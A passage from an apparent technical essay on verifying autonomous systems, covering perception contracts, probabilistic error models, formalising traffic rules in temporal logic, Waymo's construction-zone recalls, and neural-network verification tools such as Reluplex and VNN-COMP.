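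Their method starts with a controller that engineers have already proved safe under perfect perception, using an invariant. Let p stand for the true position and heading, and e for the network's estimate. A perception contract is a condition C(p, e) such that:

if the invariant holds, the true values are p, and C(p, e) holds, then the action the controller chooses on the basis of e keeps the invariant true.

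Safety follows by induction if each estimate satisfies the contract and the mathematical model covers everything the real vehicle can do. A computer can check this implication, but only testing can show whether the network's estimates satisfy the contract.

The permitted error varies with the situation. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a worse estimate than a car at the edge and pointing outwards. The contracts are therefore complicated, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write them by hand. In their tool, a learning program proposes a contract that covers the harmless errors in the training data. A solver then looks for an estimate that satisfies the contract but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program proposes another contract.

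They applied this to a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane at about 10 km/h, using 24,144 simulated images of two-, four- and six-lane roads by day and at dawn. Their original invariant required the car to get closer to the centre line at every step. It failed even for a nearly perfect network, because the slightest error close to the line puts the car on the wrong side. They relaxed the requirement near the centre, where getting closer isn't necessary for staying in the lane.

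They then divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of them, every training image led to a harmless action. In the other ten, some images led to actions that broke the invariant, for instance when the car was near the edge and facing outwards. Astorga and colleagues state that the car with this network is not safe. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, their most detailed search produced contracts for all 40 regions, but in the ten regions with harmful actions, the contracts cover only the harmless images.

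On 800 further simulated drives, the contracts distinguished harmless estimates from harmful ones 99.9 per cent of the time in the good regions and 80 to 89 per cent in the bad ones. These figures measure the contracts' accuracy, not the network's. A valid contract admits no estimate that breaks the invariant, so its only mistakes should be rejecting harmless estimates. This guarantee is not quite complete, because the solver sometimes returned only spurious counterexamples and Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract, which they acknowledge is not strictly a proof.

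A contract can also reveal an error that would go unnoticed in an ordinary test drive. In one image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes and pointing towards the middle one. The network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller fails to steer right. At low speed the invariant still holds and the drive looks normal. At higher speed the same estimate would lead to a violation of the invariant. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed.

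Such a test requires the true position, which engineers can measure on an instrumented track but not on an ordinary road. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore reverses the mapping, so that it takes an estimate and returns the range of error around it. The controller can then allow for that uncertainty while driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the vehicle computes the possible true states and uses a measure of risk to choose which of them to act on.

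Other successors identify the conditions in which perception is good enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and found that a low sun could make the system unsafe. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the method to identify the environmental conditions in which a landing system stays on course, using images from simulations and Google Earth. Operators can use such results to set rules, such as one against landing into a low sun, provided that a person or a system can tell when the conditions no longer hold.

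### Replacing the network with its error rates

A network that breaks its contract once in a thousand images may still be safe enough, but the contract gives no probability of an accident. Watson, Alur and colleagues make this criticism of contracts in general in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They build on *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a case study by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues that does calculate a probability.

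The study examined an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not analyse the network's internal calculations at all. They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted its answers. For heading, the rates were:

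| True heading | Network reports left | Network reports straight | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They put these rates, and a similar set for position, into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. At every step, the model draws an estimate according to the measured rates, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state.

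In the published model, an aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight has a 61 per cent chance of going straight on, a 27 per cent chance of turning right needlessly and a 12 per cent chance of turning left needlessly. After the right turn, there is a 3.7 per cent chance that errors in both position and heading cause another right turn, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The chance of leaving the limits this way within two decisions is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. That would be alarming in a real aircraft, but the model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. It is coarse, since a single turn moves the aircraft a whole category.

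Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the basic design with one that checks each image as it arrives. They had found patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image triggers one of these patterns, the system takes another image, and it aborts after several failures. In the data, 82.1 per cent of images passed, and the network's heading accuracy on those was 76 per cent, up from 70 per cent without the check. In the two-step example, the check cuts the chance of leaving the limits from about 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

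The model also gives a very low chance of an abort, which is harder to believe. It assumes that each new image has the same 17.9 per cent chance of failing, so it puts the chance of three failures in a row at about 0.6 per cent. But glare that spoils the first image will probably spoil the next two.

The measured rates are uncertain as well. In 2,101 images with the aircraft pointing left, the network never reported right. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but left out errors that never occurred in their data. They could not compute the intervals beyond four steps in two hours, whereas the basic calculation covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

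All of this assumes that the 11,108 images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on bright images and 53.87 per cent on dark ones, so a single table of averages describes neither condition accurately. They built a separate table for each condition and derived a bound on the chance of failure that holds for any sequence of bright and dark conditions.

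Someone still has to list the conditions in advance. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with an environment that was not on the list. It gives each error rate a range instead of a single value, and proves a minimum chance of safety for all rates within the ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely the error rates there are to fall within those ranges. The result has two parts, for example 95 per cent confidence that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 99 per cent chance of a safe run.

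Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to handle errors that come in runs. In the simplest form of this method, engineers record 99 complete drives, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that every error in a new drive under the same conditions will be below the 95th value. Errors within a drive can depend on one another in any way, because each drive counts as one observation. Geng and colleagues set different limits for different regions of position and speed, so that large errors in one region don't raise the limit everywhere, and then compute every place the vehicle could reach. On a simulated car that climbs a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave tighter results than limits that vary only with time.

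This is probably the most promising of these repairs, since it combines a statistical statement about perception with a proof about motion without assuming independent errors. But its confidence levels are far below what a road car needs. To limit the chance of a larger error to one in a million drives, the simple procedure needs about a million recorded drives, all under the conditions in which the car will be used.

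### What a narrow interface throws away

Contracts and error tables both depend on an interface, a short list of quantities that perception passes on. Critics of modular driving software object to this interface. In *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), a director of autonomy at General Motors argues that a model trained end to end, from sensors to trajectory, has no such bottleneck and adapts better to new situations. The Tempe crash supports this argument. Uber's interface reduced a person walking steadily across the road to a changing label and a stationary point. A model trained end to end might have learned to slow down for anything moving towards its path, without classifying it.

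Engineers can also keep the interface and pass more information through it, as Uber did when it kept each object's history. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a report of a pedestrian include the evidence for it, how long it remains valid, how uncertain it is and in which conditions it is reliable. If perception can't determine a fact, it should report "unknown". This makes the module harder, but not impossible, to check. With "unknown" as a third value, the seven facts of the lane-changing program have 2,187 combinations instead of 128.

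Joint training also does not guarantee that a model uses the extra information. If its training data contain few people crossing at night, it may never learn to use it. Agarwal concedes that purely end-to-end systems need a lot of data and are hard to inspect and validate. In the Tempe crash, investigators could separate the wrong labels from the bad braking rules because the system had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. With a network that lacked those intermediate steps, they would have had only the images and the commands.

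The trajectory planner in General Motors' own design receives recognisable objects and a map, as well as embeddings, which are the long lists of numbers that the network uses internally. Further checks then apply physical limits and traffic rules to the trajectory. Agarwal presents this as a way to keep the advantages of both approaches, but he argues from the design and gives no driving results.

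The design preserves information, but it weakens the fourth premise of the argument for a verifiable module. Engineers can check whether "pedestrian, 20 m ahead" is true by comparing it with the road, but they can't check an embedding this way because it has no agreed meaning. If the planner's choice depends on an embedding, checking the listed objects no longer shows that the choice was based on facts.

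## Writing down what the system must do

The model checker found no history in which the motorway car accelerates without believing "safe". That result doesn't show that "accelerate only if safe" was the right requirement, or the only one the car needed. Engineers who build cars and aircraft seem to have a head start, because legislators have already written many of the requirements. But legislators wrote them for people, who fill in what the text leaves out.

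### From a sentence to a formula

Even a seemingly simple road marking can involve many rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty for a solid white line down the middle of a road, all derived from German court decisions. Under the simplest, a driver on a road with this line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking.

They give a version in Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. It bans overtaking when all of these conditions hold:

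- The driver and the other vehicle are driving in the same lane.
- The next lane carries oncoming traffic.
- A solid white line separates the two lanes.
- The driver overtakes by using the oncoming lane.

The original sentence doesn't include the condition that the line divides opposing traffic. The program needs it because a solid line can also mark the edge of the carriageway, and another of the twenty rules lets drivers cross an edge line.

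An engineer then has to decide what counts as overtaking. One rule forbids crossing the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped while waiting to turn left, so "driving in the same lane" has to include stationary vehicles. That definition also covers a broken-down van, so a car that applied the ban literally would wait behind the van until it was removed.

Timing causes more trouble. The Prolog version requires the driver to be in the original lane. If the car tests the conditions from moment to moment, the ban lapses as soon as the car has moved fully into the oncoming lane, which is when it matters most. A formula in temporal logic avoids this:

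□(solid line beside the car → ¬in the oncoming lane)

This is too strict for a driver who began to overtake where the line was still broken. The courts require that driver to abandon the manoeuvre if it can only continue in the other lane. Under the formula, the car breaks the rule as soon as the solid line begins, whatever it does next.

Abandoning the manoeuvre also takes time. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and has drawn level with the cab of a lorry doing 20 m/s. It has to drop back 20 m to pull in behind the lorry. If it brakes at 5 m/s², this takes four seconds and 60 m in the oncoming lane. The engineer could therefore add a deadline to the formula using metric temporal logic, which puts time limits on "always" and "eventually". Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work Zin and colleagues describe, used this logic to formalise German motorway rules by hand.

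But a four-second deadline would let the car pull in ahead of the lorry, which the courts forbid, because at its present speed it gains enough distance (15 m) in three seconds. The formula would also have to require the car to start braking, and no court has set the deadline.

Engineers also have to state when a duty ends. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. The natural operator for this duty is "until". "p U q" holds if p stays true at every moment until q becomes true:

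□(stopped for a bus signal → (stationary U signal off))

This formula is too strong, because the standard "until" also requires q to happen eventually. No proof about the car can establish that the bus driver will ever switch the signal off. Logicians therefore use a "weak until", which also holds if the signal stays on and the car stays stopped for ever.

Some duties have no clear end. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Whoever writes the requirements has to decide how long an officer's directions remain valid once the car can't see the officer.

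One of the German rules allows a driver to cross the line "only in exceptional cases" and doesn't list them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) suggests one exception for road rules generally, which is driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Engineers can't rely on common sense to identify every exception, though. The same paper notes that German law at the time did not let drivers break a speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one life to save another.

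The model checker would accept the formula with "unless the case is exceptional" added, but the module would then need the belief "exceptional". Whoever wrote the code that produces this belief would still have to decide which cases are exceptional.

### The Rules of the Air and the Highway Code

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) tested how far this approach could go with an aircraft, using three of the UK's Rules of the Air. Under these rules, two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft must not taxi without permission.

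They first modelled a basic control system and checked it with SPIN, a widely used model checker. They then wrote a more sophisticated controller as a Gwendolen agent and checked it with AJPF. Both satisfied the chosen rules. In the notation used for the rescue robot, the head-on rule becomes roughly:

□(B head-on → ◇turn right)

The original rule applies when there is danger of collision, which a pilot judges from distance, speed and heading. The formula replaces that judgement with a single belief that the agent receives from outside. The proof covers only what the agent does with that belief. The three rules are also a small part of what a pilot has to know. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a 2014 study by Webster and colleagues, combined the proofs with flight simulation and added requirements drawn from airmanship,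 the good practice that pilots expect of one another.

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) did similar work on roads in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle and Road Junction Regulations*. They encoded three junction rules from the UK Highway Code and proved 30 properties of a simulated car. They checked 12 of these on the agent program itself with AJPF, and the other 18 on a design model with clocks, using UPPAAL. UPPAAL can express times, which AJPF cannot, but the timing results hold for the design model, so someone still has to show that the program matches it.

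The traffic, signs and other road users were simulated, so the agent was given facts such as "there is a safe gap". On a real road, an engineer has to define what makes a gap safe. Suppose a car needs five seconds to emerge from a side road and get up to speed. A vehicle approaching at 30 mph covers 67 m in that time, and one approaching at 60 mph covers 134 m. The engineer would therefore have to define "approaching" by arrival time, which depends on an estimate of the other vehicle's speed. A fixed distance such as 100 m would make the car wait needlessly for slow traffic and pull out in front of fast traffic. The engineer would also have to define when the duty to give way ends, because if a fast car appears when the emerging car is already halfway out, stopping across the lane may be the worst thing the emerging car can do.

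These studies show that engineers can encode selected rules and prove that an agent follows them. They are weaker evidence that engineers could encode a whole code of conduct, because rules interact.

### When requirements conflict

The Rules of the Air, for example, include two rules that can conflict. When two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, one rule requires each to turn right and the other requires each to make its turns to the left. If an engineer writes the two as separate formulas with no order of priority, no program can satisfy both. A model checker can find the conflict if the model includes an aerodrome and an oncoming aircraft at the same moment, but it can't determine which rule should take priority.

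The usual remedy is to rank the requirements. Zin and colleagues mention Rulebooks, a framework that gives road vehicles a prioritised set of constraints. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied ranking to ethics in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. Their agent has a ranked list of principles, and when every available plan would break at least one, it picks the plan whose violations rank as least serious. Suppose an unmanned aircraft must land immediately, either on a road with people on it or in a field where it will damage a fence. If it ranks harm to people as worse than harm to property, it chooses the field.

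Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its ranking and its beliefs. This is useful because a programming mistake could otherwise make the agent violate a sensible ranking. But the proof would still hold if the designers had ranked protecting fences above protecting people. It also depends on the agent knowing which plans lead to which harms, which is often the hardest part of an emergency.

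Ranking also affects how investigators should interpret a violation. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because its software has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because its software assesses this as the only way to avoid an accident. Both cars may record the same speed, but the first needs better information, while the second may be doing what its designers intended.

### Translating traffic law with language models

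In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. Experts could translate individual rules by hand, but the work was slow. Language models have since become the most common way to translate plain language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

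Traffic law is harder to formalize than most benchmark sentences. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty white-line rules into Prolog using three methods, and judged the results by hand. All three methods gave the model 60 ready-made terms, such as "driving on" and "separated by line".

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted English with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
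| Ordinary English with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Ordinary English with four guided steps and no examples | 15 of 20 | 25% |

In the guided method, the model first identifies who does what and under which conditions, then describes the scene in words, writes the logic and explains it. This seems a sensible way to bring out unstated facts. The guided method succeeded on four rules where the plain one failed, and failed on one where the plain one succeeded. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the test is too small to show that the guided method works better.

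Some errors were logical, as when the plain method wrote "and" instead of "or" for a lane marked for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Other errors arose because Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans. The translations also did not consistently specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

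GPT-4.1 translated vague phrases like "sufficient distance" into labels such as "safe distance" with no number attached, which is faithful to the law because the law gives no number. A better model will not remove this vagueness. A model could propose a number, but someone with the authority to adopt it would have to do so.

Errors in translation are also harder to catch than errors in proofs, because a proof checker accepts any well-formed requirement, however wrong. One partial safeguard is to translate each rule several times and compare the results. In this test, at least one method was right and at least one was wrong on ten of the twenty rules, so a comparison could have flagged those rules for a lawyer. All the methods failed on three other rules, and a comparison might have missed those errors if the methods had failed in the same way.

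People can also write requirements in a restricted form of English that ordinary software translates by fixed rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes one such tool, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Translating by fixed rules removes the risk of a mistranslation, but people still have to write each requirement correctly.

### The long-tail argument

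All this work on individual rules invites an objection. Most driving is routine, but a "long tail" of situations each occur very rarely and together occur quite often. Supporters of learned control can argue as follows:

1. Open roads produce situations that no author foresaw.
2. Written rules cover only the situations their authors foresaw.
3. Learned models generalise to situations that were not in their training data.
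4. A learned controller is therefore safer on open roads.

The claim about open roads is well supported, but some popular examples don't fit it. Waymo's recalls concern school buses, police officers directing traffic, roadworks and floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. Any driving instructor could have listed these situations in advance. Recalls are also a biased sample, since an event that happens only once may never lead to one. Better evidence is that thirty familiar road features, each present or absent, have more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to consider.

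Specific instructions such as "at roadworks, merge left" can fail in situations their authors didn't foresee, such as a merge to the right, but general prohibitions can still apply. A rule that a car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear covers a fallen piano as well as a stationary lorry, even if the rule's author never thought of pianos. The safe-gap theorem similarly covers anything the leading car does within its braking and acceleration limits. To follow the stopping rule, the car's perception system must detect the piano, though it need not identify it.

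Even if engineers cannot write down how to drive, they might still be able to write a short list of things a car must never do and leave the rest to a learned controller. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt at such a list.

The reply is a good one for collisions, but a car can avoid every prohibited state and still drive badly. A parked car breaks none of the rules about moving traffic. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may block an ambulance or stop on a railway crossing. Alice's protective braking helped strand the van in the middle of an intersection. Good driving also involves judgements that no ban covers, such as leaving a cyclist more room on a windy day. Luckcuck accepts that learning suits problems where people can't easily describe how to reach a decision. For high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, he would still use explicit rules, because people can inspect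 them.

Learned models generalise on average, but safety depends on the cases where they don't. TaxiNet, for example, was far less accurate on dark images than on bright ones. A learned controller will produce some action in any situation, which may be better than what a rule-based module does when it has no suitable plan. But the learned controller may also apply a learned pattern where it doesn't fit, for instance by treating a gap between two cones as a lane. A rule-based module can at least have a default, such as slowing down and asking for help, provided that it detects that the situation is unfamiliar.

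Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because safety also depends on ordinary driving. Suppose a car meets ten unforeseen situations per million miles. A rule-based car that mishandles half of them fails five times, and a learned car that mishandles a tenth of them fails once. The learned car is then safer overall only if it makes fewer than four extra mistakes per million miles, compared with the rule-based car, in the situations that both sets of designers foresaw. These figures are invented, but any real comparison needs actual figures for the same quantities.

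### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is a hard test for both sides. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events of April and May and the repair that followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report the contents of a later recall filing on the autumn events.

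| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes |
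| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall with the remedy still in development |

In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present.

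According to NHTSA's report on the spring events, the cars entered construction zones because the software inappropriately gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

Less is known about what went wrong in the autumn. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". Wilkins quotes a phrase that comes closer to stating a cause, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits it to the California regulator, although his link leads to the federal recall filing. The phrase describes what the cars did but not which component was at fault, so it is no basis for blaming a neural network, a written rule or the checks between them.

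The events are poor evidence for the long-tail argument in its usual form. Nobody failed to foresee roadworks, and by November Waymo had already carried out one recall over them. They are equally poor evidence for written rules. An engineer could prove this requirement in an afternoon:

□(B lane closed → ¬enter the lane)

A car that never formed the belief "lane closed" would satisfy the requirement while driving past the cones. The spring filing also mentions priorities, which raises the question of whether the requirement is right. If a lorry stops dead ahead, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go, so an absolute ban on entering it would be wrong. But if people are working in the lane, it may be the worst place to go, and a ranking that puts avoiding the lorry first would be wrong unless the car can tell whether anyone is there.

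As an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways nationwide. Engineers can state that requirement in a few words and check it against a map, but it rules out all freeway driving.

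## Whether an end-to-end learned controller can itself be verified

A rule such as "never enter a lane the module believes is closed" needs a component that holds the belief "lane closed". A single network that turns camera images into steering has no such belief to inspect, so engineers who want a proof about it have to work with its inputs and outputs. For a network N, they ask:

Is there an input x that satisfies P(x) and for which the output N(x) satisfies Q?

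P is a precondition that describes the inputs of interest, and Q describes the forbidden outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P and leads to an output that satisfies Q. If a tool shows that no counterexample exists, the network never produces a forbidden output for any input that P describes. The model checker gave the same kind of guarantee for the motorway car's module, but that module could receive only a finite number of combinations of facts, whereas a network's inputs can take infinitely many values.

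### A network with two units

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by trained weights and adds them up. In a very common design, it passes on the sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise, which gives the function max(0, z). Here is a network with two such units:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that any output above 1 is forbidden.

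The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output is at most 1. The second unit's output is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the first unit reaches its maximum only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

An exact method uses the fact that each unit is either on (passing on its sum) or off (passing on zero). Once the states of both units are fixed, y is a linear function of the input.

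| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 1. But two units required four cases, and each additional unit can double that number. A network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Modern tools avoid checking most of these cases. If x₂ could only go up to 0.4, the second unit would always be off, and a tool could skip every case where it is on. Tools can also split on one unit and recalculate the ranges. Splitting on the second unit gives two cases. When x₂ is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and the first gives at most 1. When x₂ is at least 0.5, each unit gives at most 0.5. In both cases y is at most 1, so no further splits are needed. Much of the skill in building these tools lies in choosing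 where to split. Splitting on the first unit here would not have worked, because the ranges still allow 1.5 when that unit is on.

The best tools also replace each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. Over the ranges in this example:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

max(0, x₂ − 0.5) ≤ x₂/2

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2, which is at most 1. This proves the requirement without any splitting, because the lines preserve both units' dependence on the same x₂. In larger networks the lines are often too loose to prove the requirement on their own, so tools combine them with splitting.

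No known method verifies every network quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest of a large class of search problems. The proof shows how to turn any of a standard set of puzzles, which ask whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true together, into a question about a network. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, a network can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A tool that quickly answered every question about networks would therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly too.

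### The aircraft networks

*Reluplex* was also the first convincing demonstration of verification on networks with a real purpose. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

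Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. The new tool extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets a unit's output temporarily differ from max(0, z) and then corrects it. It splits a unit into cases only when that unit needs repeated correction. Katz and colleagues often found that once the tool had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

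One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stay on the favourable side of a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The tool proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. On average, each proof took about 2 hours 40 minutes and 37,000 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

The tool also found a real fault in one network. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should have either repeated that advisory or advised "clear of conflict", but for some input it did neither. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Another requirement was too strict. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory.

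The same networks are now easy to verify. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verification tools, three tools answered all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner took about two seconds on many of the questions. Some of this improvement comes from running the tools on graphics processors, but much comes from better bounds.

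Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory, so none shows that two aircraft stay apart. That would also require a model of how the aircraft move between advisories, like the one for the two cars on the motorway. A separate competition, described in a 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues, covers this "closed-loop" problem, in which a network's output affects its next input.

### What the tools can handle now

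In 2025 the competition had eight teams and 16 sets of questions in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). By 2026 it had grown to thirteen tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding tool, so AI is making verification tools easier to write, as well as proofs.

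| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | A range of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller joined to a camera model | 203,000 | A range of positions, headings and conditions | 60 of 60 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of an image | 18 of 18 |
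| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of various sizes to an image | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image | 123 of 200 |

The contestants vote on which sets go into the main track, and the people who propose a set choose its questions, so the 94 per cent is not the chance of success on an arbitrary network. For the transformer set, the proposers removed the questions that a basic method could already answer, which lowered the score on that set.

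Still, the table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner answered every question about a network with 138 million parameters but only about three-fifths of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain multiplications and other operations that straight lines approximate poorly. The size of the region matters too, because most units never change state in a narrow one. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests on an ACAS Xu network, shrinking the region around a point to a tenth of its width cut the proof time from four hours to six seconds.

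The verification tools make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof, because the proposers had removed almost every question with a known counterexample. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

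Rounding errors also make it less clear what "proved" means. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one question must therefore have received both answers, but the judges penalised nobody. This was probably a borderline case, because the rules accept without penalty a counterexample that breaks the requirement only to within a small numerical tolerance. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the car needs.

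Current driving models, such as Tesla's, are far too large for these tools. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that existing verifiers work only on networks far smaller than the large pretrained models that now control robots. Verifiers may well come to handle larger networks. Questions about ACAS Xu that took them hours in 2017 took seconds in 2026, even though the worst-case difficulty of the problem had not changed.

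### No formula for a pedestrian

Even if a tool could handle a network of any size, an engineer would still have to write P and Q to verify that a car brakes for pedestrians. Q is easy to write because it only describes a braking command that is too weak. P would have to be a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian ahead. Even a tiny colour image of 32 by 56 pixels is a list of 5,376 numbers, and nobody can write such a formula over those numbers.

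This obstacle does not depend on the network's size. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network had only about 250,000 parameters, fewer than some networks in the table, but an engineer still could not have written "the road bends left" as a condition on its pixels. Engineers could write the ACAS Xu requirements because each input already had a meaning, so "the other aircraft is far away" became a limit on one number. Zheng and colleagues write that safety requirements concern objects and their relations in space and time rather than pixels.

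The engineer could use a second network to define P, for example by counting an image as showing a pedestrian whenever a trusted detector reports one. But then a proof would show only that the two networks agree. If both missed people in dark clothing, the proof would still succeed.

### Proofs about nearby images

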